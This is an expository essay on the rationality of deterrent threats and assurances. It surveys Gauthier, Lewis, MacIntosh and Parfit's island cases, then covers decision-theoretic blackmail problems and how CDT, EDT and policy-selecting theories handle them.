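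The argument looks like wishful thinking, since retaliation isn't rational just because the government would benefit if it were. MacIntosh suggests in Gauthier's defence that standards of rationality, unlike facts about whether a bridge will hold, may depend on what people gain by following them. An agent that picks the most advantageous disposition and then acts on it can deter attacks that an act-level agent can't, provided that other people can recognise its disposition. It therefore achieves its own aims better, and Gauthier concluded that it is the rational one.

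This is a case for policy-level evaluation, which doesn't require the government to follow old intentions blindly. MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, explains that on the 1984 theory the agent should not carry out its threat if it discovers that the threat could never have made an attack less likely. The attack alone doesn't show this, because a threat that cuts the risk from 20 per cent to 2 per cent will still sometimes fail, and the government allowed for that when it formed the intention.

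Brams and Kilgour thought that Gauthier's calculation made sense only if precommitments ensured that the threats would be carried out. The expected harm of 4 in the first row does depend on the rival taking the intention seriously. If the government could reconsider after an attack and the rival expected it to, the risk might stay at 20 per cent.

### Lewis's reply

In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, David Lewis (1984) agreed with Gauthier that it can be rational to form the intention to retaliate, but denied that this makes retaliation rational. Gauthier had said in a preliminary version of his paper that nobody who accepts a deterrent policy can consistently reject the actions it requires. Lewis replied that there are two actions to judge: "To form an intention today is one thing. To retaliate tomorrow is something else." In his view, the government should form the intention but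 should not retaliate, even though forming the intention may lead it to retaliate if deterrence fails. Lewis therefore rejected the claim that it is rational to form an intention only if it would be rational to act on it.

There is no contradiction in this. A person may have good reason to take a drug that will make him behave foolishly for an hour, if a robber will leave on seeing that threats no longer work. That doesn't make the foolish behaviour wise. But Lewis's answer leaves open how a clear-headed agent could form the intention in the first place, a difficulty he raised himself in a footnote. To implant an intention in oneself, he thought, one would have to implant something that motivates one to act on it, and that would be a desire. The act would then satisfy one of the agent's own desires, so perhaps it would be rational. Lewis answered that if the new desire doesn't fit with the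 agent's other desires, acting on it is rational only in the minimal sense that it satisfies that one desire, without serving the agent's desires as a whole.

If Lewis is right, a perfectly rational agent might turn itself into one that carries out ignored threats, but carrying them out would be irrational. An agent that was still perfectly rational after the attack would not retaliate.

Lewis also doubted that real nuclear deterrence has this structure. After a large attack, he argued, a commander-in-chief would know roughly where some of the bombs had fallen, but not how much of the country would survive or whether the enemy had more weapons ready to fire. A counterattack might destroy those weapons or help to stop the war, so nobody could know that retaliation would achieve only revenge. A government could therefore intend to retaliate only as far as it seemed useful at the time. Lewis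 thought this intention would deter any enemy, since even a counterattack limited to unfired missiles would do terrible damage, and the enemy couldn't be sure it would stop there. If so, a government needn't intend useless revenge, and Kavka's first condition doesn't hold. Kavka expected few real cases to meet that condition, because bluffing is usually a promising alternative.

### The chance to think again

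Another objection to Gauthier accepts his standard, that it is rational to act on whichever disposition is most advantageous to have. MacIntosh, who had made a similar argument about agreements to cooperate, credits the objection to the philosopher Mark Vorobej. A disposition to retaliate is the most advantageous one before an attack, but afterward there is nothing left to deter, and a disposition of restraint becomes the most advantageous. The government still has a moment before it must decide whether to launch its missiles. If it applies Gauthier's standard again in that moment, it will adopt restraint and not retaliate. Both the government and its rival can foresee this before any attack.

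Gauthier answered that a disposition won't deter anyone if the agent drops it as soon as it becomes disadvantageous, so the advantageous disposition must be one that the agent keeps. MacIntosh replied that this shows only why the government would like to be unable to reconsider, and gives it no reason not to reconsider if it can. He also considered an irrevocable disposition, which would be like a doomsday machine inside the agent's head. Acquiring one might be rational, but it would launch the missiles whatever the agent by then preferred, and it is doubtful that this would count as a choice. The 1984 theory, however, was supposed to show that an agent could freely and rationally choose to retaliate.

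### Why Gauthier changed his mind

Ten years later, in *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) withdrew his defence of deterrence, though for a different reason. He still thought that a rational agent sometimes has to act in ways that are not best from that moment on, but he now saw an important difference between keeping an assurance and carrying out a threat.

Gauthier takes his example of an assurance from David Hume. Two farmers have crops that ripen a week apart, and each would do better if they harvested both fields together. The farmer whose crops ripen first needs his neighbour's help now and can return it only later. He is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect, and he doesn't care about his neighbour. In figures Gauthier uses for a related example, the first farmer gets 5 if he harvests alone, 8 if the neighbour helps and he returns the help,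 and 10 if she helps and he doesn't. Once she has helped, he would gain 2 by breaking his word. But if she can tell that he reasons this way, she won't help, and he will get only 5.

Gauthier thinks the farmer should sincerely promise to help and keep the promise. The farmer can't choose to promise sincerely and then not help, because a person who plans to break a promise isn't making it sincerely. Of the courses of action he can choose as a whole, promising and then helping is the best.

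Not every assurance should be kept, however. Gauthier's test is whether, when the time comes, the agent expects to do better by keeping the assurance than he would have done if he had never given one. The farmer passes, since 8 is more than 5. Gauthier also describes a person who promises to meet someone tomorrow, come what may, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. He fails the test and may break his promise. A buyer who offers $100 for something that the seller would have sold for $50 should still pay if it is worth more than $100 to him, because the deal leaves him better off than no deal would have.

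By this test it is rational to drink Kavka's toxin, because a million dollars and a day's illness is better than no money and no illness, which is what the man would have had without the intention to drink. Gauthier thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". He points out that, if nothing else would convince the billionaire, it would be worth spending the night strapped to a couch with a tube set to release the toxin into one's mouth in the morning. Deciding to drink gets the same money with less discomfort.

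His example of a threat also involves two farmers, who share a lane to the public road and have always maintained it together. The first proposes to stop, knowing that the second needs the lane and will maintain it alone if he has to. The second threatens to let the lane fall into ruin. If the first stops helping anyway, carrying out the threat would leave the second with no usable lane. He would have been better off making no threat and maintaining the lane alone, so the threat fails the test that the harvest assurance passed.

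When an agent has to keep an assurance that worked, he has already received what he wanted. For example, his neighbour has helped with the harvest, and he must now return the help. But he has to decide whether to carry out a threat only if it has failed, and then he has gained nothing to make up for the loss from carrying it out. The same is true in the threat game, where a threatener who punishes a refusal ends up worse off than if he had made no threat.

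Gauthier had earlier argued that the agent should carry out the threat if it was a good bet when he made it. Gauthier now objected that an agent who does this ignores what the threat's failure has shown him. He made the threat because he believed that it was his best course of action, and its failure shows that this belief was false, however reasonable it was at the time. A successful assurance doesn't show the agent that he was mistaken in this way.

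Gauthier still held that a rational agent can't intend to do what it expects to be irrational. He therefore concluded that it can't sincerely make an isolated threat of this kind, however useful the threat might be. In Kavka's case, he now denied that it is rational for the government to form the intention to retaliate.

This has a drawback, because some assurances are gambles too. In the related harvest example, there is a 20 per cent chance that returning the neighbour's help will leave the farmer with 0 instead of 8. On average he would get 6.4 from exchanging help, more than the 5 he gets alone. But if he is unlucky, keeping his word will leave him worse off than if he had never given it, and then he has no reason to keep it. The only promise he can honestly make is to help if he is lucky. The neighbour would get 8 on average from that promise and 9 from not helping at all, so she refuses.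 A rule that spares the farmer from ever knowingly keeping a losing bargain therefore also prevents an exchange that would benefit him on average.

### A policy of threatening, and apocalyptic threats

By considering general policies, Gauthier recovered part of what he had given up. A firm may have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. In a particular case, retaliation may cost more than it brings in, even counting the effects on the firm's reputation. But Gauthier thinks retaliating is still rational if the policy as a whole has left the firm better off than it would have been without it. The agent now compares how it has done with how it would have done without the whole policy, rather than without one threat.

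Gauthier's test and standard game theory can give different answers in the chain store case. Suppose the store adopts a policy of fighting every entrant, nineteen rivals stay out, and the twentieth enters. The store ends with 95 if it fights and 97 if it shares. Without the policy, it would have earned 40. On Gauthier's test it should fight, because 95 is more than 40, even though no later rival remains to be deterred. On standard game theory it should share, because 97 is more than 95. With only one town, both approaches favour sharing, because a store that fights gets 0 and one that never made a threat would have got 2.

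A defender of act-level evaluation will object that the store has already earned the 95 and won't lose it by sharing. Gauthier replies that a store that planned to make this exception could not sincerely have adopted the policy. This reply works only if the rivals can tell a sincere policy from a false one. Gauthier must also answer the objection that the store can reconsider after the last rival has entered.

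Even a good policy can't justify every threat. Gauthier calls a threat "apocalyptic" if carrying it out would bring disaster on the threatener. Making such a threat may be an excellent bet if it is very unlikely to fail. But if it did fail, carrying it out would do the agent more harm than all the good the agent had gained, or could still hope to gain, from its policy of threatening. The agent would then be better off if it had never had the policy, so it would have no reason to carry out the threat. Because the agent can foresee this, it can't sincerely make the threat. A mutually destructive nuclear threat seems to be apocalyptic in this sense. In the earlier illustration, retaliation brings the harm to 200, but the government would have suffered at most 100 if it had never threatened.

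Gauthier admitted that this could leave an agent helpless when a sincere apocalyptic threat would have saved it. But an agent that always carried out the threats that had looked best beforehand would sometimes have to continue on a course it knew was leading to disaster. He concluded that no account of rational choice can guarantee that an agent's life goes as well as possible when judged from every point in time.

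He also suggested that a policy of making threats may be worthwhile only when some other people are not fully rational. A rational target might respond with a policy of resisting threats. If everyone were fully rational, threats "might prove altogether irrational", but assurances would still be useful.

### When to stick to a plan

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen studied the more general problem of when an agent should keep to a plan that it would no longer choose afresh. He defended what he called resolute choice. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that is best overall and then carries it out because it adopted it, even if a fresh comparison at that point would favour something else. What he called a sophisticated chooser instead predicts what it will want to do later and adopts only plans that it expects to carry out, which is backward induction applied to its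 own future decisions.

McClennen therefore rejected the assumption that an agent must judge the rest of a plan without regard to what came before. This removes the usual reason for calling retaliation irrational, that it looks bad when judged from the attack onwards. His main argument was that resolute choosers do better because they don't have to spend resources on binding themselves or give up good plans that they couldn't trust themselves to finish. This argument is most persuasive when a resolute chooser who finishes the plan ends up better off than a sophisticated chooser would have. That is true of the farmer who returns his neighbour's help, but not of a government that retaliates after its nuclear threat has failed. In the government's case, a defender of resolute choice has to rely on how good the plan looked before the attack.

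Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that people with limited time and attention need fairly stable plans to coordinate what they do from day to day and with one another. It is often reasonable not to reconsider a plan, because constant reconsidering would defeat its purpose. He later added a test for cases in which the agent does reconsider, which is whether it would be glad at the end that it had kept to the plan. Someone who resolves to drink only one glass of wine at dinner may then want a second, but be glad the next morning that he refused it.

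The man who drinks the toxin would have no such reason to be glad, since he would have had the same money without getting ill. Bratman therefore denied that it is rational to drink, and Gauthier notes their disagreement. The same test counts against retaliation in Kavka's case, because a government that wants only to minimise harm would later regret retaliating. On Bratman's approach, then, retaliating would still be irrational, and if a rational agent can foresee this, it can't settle on a plan to retaliate.

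### Changing one's aims

MacIntosh thinks neither of Gauthier's theories succeeds. The objection about thinking again also applies to assurances. Once the neighbour has helped with the harvest, intending not to help her in return serves the farmer best. As long as he keeps his original desires and uses them to judge his intentions, he will find it rational to change his mind, and the neighbour can predict this.

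In his later paper MacIntosh adds that the 1994 theory gives contradictory advice about threats. Suppose a government could have itself brainwashed into wanting to punish attackers, and that this would almost certainly prevent an attack. The government has strong reason to accept the treatment, because refusing would leave it exposed to disaster. But the treatment would produce just the kind of intention that Gauthier's theory forbids. MacIntosh also questions the contrast between assurances and threats. A person who keeps an assurance is better off than if he had never given it, but he too passes up something better that he could have at that moment. MacIntosh asks why a rational agent who can do that can't also carry out a threat.

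MacIntosh's own solution is for the agent to revise its aims. The government at first wants only to minimise harm. It sees that it would achieve this aim better if it wanted to retaliate against an attacker, so it replaces the old desire with the new one. If an attack comes, retaliating is the best way to get what it now wants. Similarly, the farmer comes to care more about keeping his word than about his original goals. MacIntosh can therefore keep the orthodox rule that a rational agent does whatever best serves its aims at the time. He rejects the assumption, shared by Gauthier and his critics, that the agent's aims must stay the same throughout.

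Changing its aims also prevents a government from backing down when it reconsiders after an attack, because a government that now wants to retaliate has no reason of its own to return to its old aim. MacIntosh expects many philosophers to regard changing one's aims merely because the change is useful as bad faith. He replies that forbidding such changes leads to contradictions like the one he finds in Gauthier's theory. His proposal requires an agent that can change what it wants, which may be no easier than intending to drink the toxin. Lewis's footnote raises a further problem. If the agent adds the new desire but fails to remove the old one, retaliation would satisfy one of its desires while frustrating the others.

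If the revision succeeds, retaliation is uncontroversially rational, just as a price war is for a store that enjoys fighting, and the threat has become a warning in Schelling's sense. MacIntosh explains how an agent that wants only to minimise harm could rationally become one that retaliates. He agrees with Gauthier's critics that an agent that still wants only to minimise harm after the attack has no reason to retaliate.

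An agent might instead keep its aims and change its beliefs about what is rational. Gauthier discusses an objector who thinks it can be rational to make oneself irrational, and says this objector might be Derek Parfit. The agent would convince itself, falsely, that it had sufficient reason to carry out its threats. If a threat then failed, the agent would carry it out, believing this was rational. According to the objector, the act would be irrational, even though it had been rational to acquire the belief behind it.

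## Parfit's island, where one person carries out every threat and another ignores them

Derek Parfit, whom Gauthier suspected of being his objector, did think that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. He defended this view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with a story about two people on a desert island. Gauthier replied, and Parfit changed the story to meet the reply in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001).

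The two people are transparent, meaning that neither can hide how he is disposed to act. At first each does only what he expects to be best for himself. Then one of them makes himself a threat-fulfiller, someone who always carries out his threats, even when it is worse for him. He has a bomb that could destroy the island, and he forces the other to work for him by threatening to explode it. Killing him wouldn't help, because the bomb goes off unless he keeps dialling a secret number. But he has to leave the other man a life worth living, since otherwise the man would lose nothing by refusing.

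The slave frees himself by becoming a threat-ignorer, someone who always ignores threats, even when doing so is worse for him. The threat-fulfiller carries out every threat he makes, but he makes threats only when he expects to gain by them. Once he sees that the slave will ignore his threats, he stops making them, because carrying one out would mean blowing himself up.

Then, by bad luck, the threat-fulfiller has a momentary lapse. He demands a coconut and threatens to kill them both if he doesn't get it. The threat-ignorer refuses, even though he knows that the bomb will then explode, and both die. Parfit calls this case Your Fatal Threat.

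The target could have saved his life by giving up a coconut. After he refused, the threatener could have gone without the coconut and lived, but he set off his bomb. Judged as individual acts, both choices were bad. The threatener's choice is bad whatever the target is like, whereas refusing would have been sensible if the threatener had been bluffing. Parfit argues mainly about the target, but most of his argument also applies to the threatener.

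The target still had good reason to become a threat-ignorer. Suppose, for illustration, that freedom is worth 100 to him, slavery 1 and death 0, and that the chance of a fatal mistake is 2 per cent. Becoming a threat-ignorer is then worth 98 on average, and remaining a slave is worth 1. Once the mistaken threat has come, however, refusing is worth 0. Giving in might mean going back to slavery, which is hardly better than death, so Parfit later adds a rescue party that has just landed on the beach. If the target hands over the coconut, he will soon be free.

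In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit assumed that the target could become a threat-ignorer only by coming to believe that ignoring threats is always rational. Parfit called the target rationally irrational because it was rational for him to acquire this belief, but still held that the belief was false and that acting on it by refusing was irrational.

### Three versions of Gauthier's principle

On Gauthier's view, as Parfit understands it, an act is rational if it results from a disposition that is good for the agent to have. But a disposition can be good for someone at one time and disastrous at another, so the view has to say which time matters. Parfit considers three versions:

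- (A) It is rational to act on a disposition if one acquired it in the reasonable belief that it would make one's life go better.
- (B) It is rational to act on a disposition if one now has reason to believe that acquiring it did make one's life go better.
- (C) It is rational to act on a disposition if one now has reason to believe that having it is making one's life go better.

Principle (A) implies that the target should keep his coconut and die. It also implies that the threatener should set off the bomb, because becoming a threat-fulfiller was a reasonable way to get a slave. Gauthier at first accepted the conclusion about the target, writing "We are unmoved" in his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*.

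He later retreated to (B), which doesn't require people to stick to a disposition they know has made their lives worse. When the fatal threat comes, the target learns that becoming a threat-ignorer is about to get him killed. He no longer has reason to think the change was good for him, so (B) doesn't require him to refuse.

Parfit answers by adding to the story. Suppose the target would have died some time ago if he hadn't become a threat-ignorer, perhaps because he would have obeyed an order that proved fatal. Acquiring the disposition has then made his life go better on the whole, even if it kills him now, so (B) implies that he should refuse the coconut and be blown up. Similarly, if the threatener would have starved without his slave's labour, (B) implies that he should set off the bomb.

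This is hard to accept, especially with the rescue party on the beach. Parfit grants that (B) has some appeal for promises, since someone who has gained from being trustworthy may think it right to stay trustworthy when it becomes a burden. But he sees no sense in a man staying loyal to a habit of ignoring threats when it will kill him, because it once saved him. He makes the same complaint about the threatener in Gauthier's early defence of deterrence, who carries out a disastrous threat because the expected benefits of her policy depended on her willingness to do so. Parfit asks, "But why should she remain faithful now?"

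Principle (B) is close to the test Gauthier adopted in *Assure and Threaten*, of whether the agent is still better off than if he had never made the commitment. The target whose disposition once saved his life is in a similar position to the chain store that fights its last rival because its policy has already earned more than the price war will cost. The store loses only 2, so fighting looks merely stubborn, but when the loss is a life, it is much harder to see why a past benefit should count as a reason.

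Parfit also argues that Gauthier can't consistently stop at (B). With rescuers on the beach, Gauthier must agree that the target would be rational to try to lose his disposition to ignore threats. Gauthier's own theory supports this, because the target would benefit from a further disposition to drop any disposition once it becomes disastrous. If it would be irrational for the target to remain a threat-ignorer when he could stop, Parfit sees no reason to think that acting as one must be rational.

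Gauthier might argue that if the target can't bring himself to hand over the coconut, it can't be true that he should, because "ought" implies "can". Parfit replies that only the target's own desires and dispositions prevent him from handing it over, and that these don't make the act impossible in the relevant sense. If they did, and if causes determine everything people do, every act would be rational. A strong disposition may excuse a person from some kinds of criticism, but it doesn't make it rational to choose a pointless death.

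### The price of the third principle

Principle (C) avoids all these results. Once the threatener makes the fatal threat, being a threat-ignorer is no longer good for the target, and once the target refuses, being a threat-fulfiller is no longer good for the threatener. So neither can appeal to (C) to justify the explosion.

But (C) also undermines the conclusion that Gauthier most wanted, that it is rational to keep promises. Being trustworthy is useful to someone while others are deciding whether to make an agreement with him, but it may not be once they have done their part and he could break his promise quickly and in secret. It would then be better for him to stop being trustworthy just long enough to break it. The farmer who is about to retire to Florida is in this position once his neighbour has helped with his harvest, so by (C) he should leave her to harvest alone.

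The table applies each principle to three choices, assuming that trustworthiness benefits a person over his whole life.

| Does the principle support the act? | Refusing the coconut in the original story | Refusing it when the disposition once saved the target's life | Keeping a promise one could safely break |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (B) | No | Yes | Yes |
| (C) | No | No | No |

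Gauthier needs "no" in both coconut columns and "yes" for the promise, and none of the three gives that result. He could argue that no one can safely break a promise because people can never hide such things. Parfit points out that this would be the old claim that honesty is always the best policy. Gauthier's theory was interesting because it was meant to show that keeping one's word is rational even when honesty isn't the best policy.

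### The robber and the drug

Parfit's other main example, Schelling's Case, is a fuller version of the earlier example of the robber and the drug, and it doesn't depend on a mistake. A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man unlocks his safe. Ignoring the threat would be irrational, but giving in is also dangerous, because the robber may kill the whole family to reduce his chance of being caught. The man has a drug that would make him briefly insane. If he takes it, the robber will probably leave without killing anyone, because he will see that threats no longer work and that the man can't call the police.

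While the drug lasts, however, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Parfit calls this a case of rational irrationality, since it was rational for the man to make himself act irrationally.

Gauthier replied that the crazy acts are good for the man because they convince the robber that threatening him is pointless. He concluded that the acts are rational on anyone's theory, and that the case doesn't show what Parfit thinks it shows. Parfit answered by removing that benefit. Suppose the robber watches the man take the drug and already knows what it does. The beatings and the burning then convince nobody and do only harm. By Gauthier's theory they are still rational, because they result from a state that is good for the man.

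Parfit found this very hard to believe. Even Hume, who set few limits on what a person might rationally want, required a rational agent to be trying to achieve his aims, and the drugged man may be trying to frustrate his. He might even do something because he believes it is irrational, and he would still be rational according to the theory. Gauthier suggested that ordinary intuitions don't matter here, because "rationality" is a technical term in both his work and Parfit's. Parfit replied that he was using the word in its ordinary sense, and that Gauthier's theory was trivial if it only gave the word a new meaning.

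The same goes for a threatener who takes a drug that guarantees he will carry out his threats. Like Lewis, Parfit could praise the decision to take the drug and still think it irrational to set off the bomb after a refusal.

### Whether a useful theory is a true one

Gauthier also argued more generally for judging dispositions instead of acts. Parfit compares Gauthier's theory with the self-interest theory, under which an act is rational if it is expected to be best for the agent. People who accept Gauthier's theory may do better, because others will trust their promises and take their threats seriously.

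In its original form, the argument started from the self-interest theory. Under that theory, we should believe Gauthier's theory if believing it would be better for us. Gauthier concluded that his theory was the true one.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan objected, in a letter to Parfit, that the self-interest theory can't support Gauthier's theory by implying that we should believe it. The two theories contradict each other, so if the self-interest theory is true, Gauthier's is false. If the self-interest theory is false, it doesn't matter what it implies we should believe. Parfit had made a similar point in *Reasons and Persons*, where he wrote that if a false theory of rationality implied that we should make ourselves believe that the Earth is flat, that would be no evidence that the Earth is flat.

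Gauthier later dropped the first step and argued for his theory directly. Parfit thinks the new argument still depends on an assumption, (D), that a belief about which acts are rational is true if holding it is in our interests. Gauthier himself imagined a demon who rewards people for certain beliefs about rationality, and agreed that those beliefs could be false. Parfit supposes that the demon rewards the belief that nobody acts rationally unless he is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie. The reward would be a reason to acquire the belief, but it wouldn't make the belief true. Two people might also profit from believing contradictory theories, which couldn't both be true.

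The same is true of a threatener who, to make his targets fear him, convinces himself that it is rational to carry out threats. His reason for acquiring the belief is practical and is not evidence that the belief is true.

### A theory that recommends its own replacement

Gauthier's best reply is that Parfit treats rational action too much like true belief. The standard for a belief is truth, which doesn't depend on what anyone gains by believing it. If actions had a similar standard, which Gauthier calls "success", an action would be successful if it led to the best life for the agent from that moment on. Ways of deliberating would then be judged by how well they led to successful actions, just as ways of forming beliefs are judged by how well they lead to truth. It would make sense to say that people sometimes profit by deliberating irrationally.

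But Gauthier sees no reason to accept such a standard. The agent wants his life to go well, and a way of deliberating can help both by recommending acts and by making other acts possible. The farmer who would keep his word can make a sincere promise, which gets him the help he needs. Gauthier therefore judges ways of deliberating by their whole effect on the agent's life, and calls an act rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it.

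This argument avoids Kagan's objection because it doesn't assume that the self-interest theory is true. It starts from the agent's aim, and the question is which way of deliberating serves that aim best. The self-interest theory sometimes implies that people would do better to deliberate in some other way. Gauthier admits that this isn't a contradiction, but he thinks that a way of deliberating that defeats its own purpose can't be the rational one if another is available that doesn't.

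In Parfit's view, the self-interest theory does not fail by its own standard. Under that theory, we should do whatever is best for us, which includes acquiring useful dispositions. It therefore agrees with Gauthier's theory about which dispositions to acquire. Someone who acquires them will later do some things that are irrational under the self-interest theory, but refusing to acquire them would have been irrational too. The two theories differ only on whether those later acts are rational.

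Parfit also denies that it counts against a theory of rationality if being rational is sometimes a curse. Someone might be rewarded for reasoning badly, and Gauthier accepted that no theory could prevent this. A philosopher could ensure that being rational is never a curse by calling any reasoning rational if it benefits the reasoner, but nobody would think this an improvement. Parfit thinks it would likewise be no improvement to call an act rational because it benefits us to be disposed to do it.

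This comparison is less convincing for the island than for the demon. The demon rewards people for what they believe, whatever they do. The threat-fulfiller gets his slave because he would carry out his threat if the slave refused, and the threat-ignorer is left alone because he would ignore any threat. A follower of Gauthier could agree that no theory can protect people from demons who punish rational thought, but still expect a theory of rational choice to do well when other people respond only to what its followers would choose. But Gauthier's theory doesn't always do well in such cases, since he came to deny that a rational agent could sincerely make an apocalyptic threat, however useful it would be.

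### Whether the act can come apart from the disposition

Lewis had already rejected Gauthier's claim that accepting a policy means accepting the acts it requires. Parfit adds that a useful policy requires only the disposition to carry out the harmful acts, not the acts themselves, because other people respond to the disposition. The acts are unwelcome side effects, and someone can accept a policy without thinking its bad side effects are good. On this view, the threat-fulfiller gained a slave because he was disposed to set off the bomb, and the explosion itself contributed nothing.

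The philosopher Richard Chappell brought this argument to LessWrong, a discussion site where many members defend policy-level evaluation, in a post called *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*. In his version, Tom carries out every threat he makes, and his neighbour Joe can see this. Tom straps on a bomb and threatens to set it off unless Joe shines his shoes, so Joe shines them. Joe then takes a pill that makes him ignore threats, and Tom, who can see the change, leaves him alone until a mental glitch makes Tom repeat the threat. Chappell thinks Joe was right to take the pill but disastrously foolish to ignore the last threat.

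Chappell was criticising a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder, to work out what is reasonable by looking at which agents end up with the most money. In Chappell's view, this confuses envying someone's disposition with envying their choice. Someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and finds only $1,000 may wish she had been disposed to take one box, because the predictor would then have put in the million. She needn't wish she had chosen only one box, since that choice would have cost her the $1,000. She would do best if she had the one-box disposition when the predictor looked and then, by some fluke, took both boxes.

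One commenter replied that "actions only ever arise from dispositions". To take both boxes, an agent needs something in its makeup that produces that choice, and a predictor able to read that makeup would have found it. By the same reasoning, a man on the island who would spare his target after a refusal is not a threat-fulfiller. Both men are transparent, so his companion would have seen this from the start and would never have become his slave. The threatener therefore can't benefit from being feared and still be free to relent. If so, Parfit is wrong to call the explosion a mere side effect, because being a threat-fulfiller means being someone who would set off the bomb after a refusal.

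Another participant tried to state the reply as an argument. An agent with the one-box disposition can't take both boxes, and "ought" implies "can", so it is false that the agent ought to take both. The same participant pointed out that this proves too much, because an agent disposed to take both boxes can't take only one, so it would also be false that this agent ought to take one. By the same reasoning, the threat-fulfiller couldn't be wrong to set off his bomb, and a man with the opposite disposition couldn't be wrong to spare his target. Since the argument would excuse whatever anyone was disposed to do, it can't show that carrying out threats is rational. The commenter who had made the original reply answered that "ought" should apply to dispositions when other people respond to them directly. On this view, Joe ought to have the best disposition, and there is no further question about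 what he ought to do. But the island's two inhabitants do seem to face that question, and Parfit's judgement about the coconut answers it.

Chappell argued in his defence that a disposition needn't determine everything a person does. Someone who nearly always ignores threats can be disposed to ignore them, even if a small irregularity in his brain will one day make him give in. A companion who could see his beliefs, desires and habits, but not every detail of his brain, would still leave him alone. If the irregularity happened to save him from the bomb, Chappell would call his giving in more rational. He conceded that the distinction between disposition and action disappears if "disposition" means a person's total makeup, which together with his circumstances determines what he does.

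The dispute depends partly on how much the target can see. If the target sees only a general tendency to carry out threats, the threatener could sometimes relent and still be feared, and Parfit's separation of act from disposition makes sense. If the target can see exactly what the threatener would do after this refusal, a threatener who would relent would not have been feared. Even then, it doesn't follow that he should set off the bomb. The target has already refused, and an agent who judges each act separately will say that relenting now can't change whether the threat worked.

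Another suggestion in the discussion was that Joe chose too crude a disposition, and would have done better to ignore all threats except those that plainly result from a mental glitch. This exception wouldn't encourage anyone to threaten him, since people don't have glitches on purpose, although it might encourage them to fake one. Parfit considers a similar exception for threats that would be disastrous to ignore, but rules it out by assuming that a disposition with exceptions would have protected the target less well. Gauthier himself had accepted that any exception might make the disposition less useful in advance. Parfit adds that if exceptions for disasters were allowed, trustworthy people could claim them too, which would weaken Gauthier's defence of promises.

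Without an exception, whether it is worth becoming a threat-ignorer depends on how often threateners make mistakes and how bad it is to give in. One commenter made this point about Tom and Joe. Suppose freedom is worth 100 to Joe, a life of shining Tom's shoes is worth 95, and death is worth 0. If *m* is the chance that Tom will one day make the fatal threat, the pill is worth 100(1 − *m*) to Joe, so he should take it only if *m* is below 5 per cent. The island slave, whose life was worth 1, should take it if *m* is below 99 per cent. If the threatener never made mistakes about his target, *m* would be zero, and a threat-ignorer would never have to choose between giving up his coconut and dying.

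## The blackmailer who can predict the answer

On Parfit's island, ignoring threats was fatal only because the threatener misjudged his target. Decision theorists have studied a better-informed threatener, who predicts how the target would respond before deciding whether to threaten him. The target's way of choosing then affects whether he is threatened.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, call their version the Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and her target. She has written a program that will publish it on the internet, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once she starts the program, nothing can stop it unless the target sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She would like the money but doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the target would pay on receiving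 her letter. She is a perfect predictor.

| What the target would do with a letter | What the blackmailer does | Target | Blackmailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Starts the program | −$1,000 | +$1,000 |
| Refuse | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse, but she wrongly expects payment | Starts the program | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |

The case in the third row never happens if her predictions are perfect, but a target holding the letter may still consider it.

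### Why CDT and EDT agents pay

A CDT agent who has received the letter asks what each act would cause. In notation due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, he chooses the act *a* with the highest value of

E[U | do(*a*), *x*].

E is the expected value, U is how good the outcome is for the agent, and *x* is what he has observed, in this case the letter. do(*a*) sets the act to *a* and changes only what the act causes. The program is already running, whatever he does. Paying costs him $1,000 and refusing costs him $1,000,000, so he pays.

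An EDT agent treats his act as evidence, so he drops the do-operator and maximises E[U | *a*, *x*]. As in the transparent Newcomb problem, he already knows what the predictor did, so his choice tells him nothing new about it. He therefore compares the same two losses and pays.

The blackmailer can follow this reasoning too, so she knows that she can safely start the program. Both agents lose $1,000 that an agent known to refuse would have kept. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that both would pay to bind themselves to refuse if they could do so before she made her prediction.

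### Choosing a policy before the letter comes

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) had used a similar case to argue for a different procedure. The blackmailer is a researcher who has obtained the source code of an artificial agent that trades on the stock market. He can release a virus that will cost him and the agent at least $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million within a day. An engineer designing the agent would see that the researcher releases the virus only against agents that would pay, and so would build one that refuses. An agent that judges each act separately would pay once it had seen the virus.

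Soares and Fallenstein define a policy as a map from observations to actions. An agent that uses policy selection compares whole policies, picks the best one, and then takes the action that policy prescribes for its current observation. Here the best policy includes refusing to pay if the virus appears, so an agent that sees the virus refuses without reconsidering whether paying would now be cheaper.

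They argue that this procedure can't do worse than choosing after the observation, because "do whatever looks best given what you have seen" is itself a policy, and a policy selector can adopt it whenever it is the best one. An agent that always chooses after looking can't imitate the policy selector. Success here means the average result over everything that might have happened, including the cases in which no virus appears. Someone who thinks only the present situation matters won't accept that measure.

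Wei Dai made policy selection one of two ideas behind updateless decision theory, which he proposed in a 2009 post on LessWrong called *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Written as a formula, the theory tells an agent to choose the policy π that maximises

Σ P₀(*o* | π) × U(*o*),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes *o*. P₀(*o* | π) is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent follows π, as the agent would have judged it before observing anything. Having found the best policy, the agent does what it prescribes for the observation *x*. A theory that updates first would instead use probabilities that already take *x* into account.

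In the Mechanical Blackmail, only the response to a letter matters, so there are two policies to compare. If the agent's policy is to pay, the blackmailer is certain to start the program, and he loses $1,000. If his policy is to refuse, she is certain not to start it, and he loses nothing. The $1,000,000 loss has probability zero under both policies, so it doesn't affect the comparison. It outweighed the $1,000 in the CDT agent's calculation only because he took the letter as given.

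MacDermott and colleagues stress that an agent needs to make both changes. If it compares policies but its probabilities still take the letter into account, it considers only cases in which the program is running, so paying looks better again.

### What FDT adds

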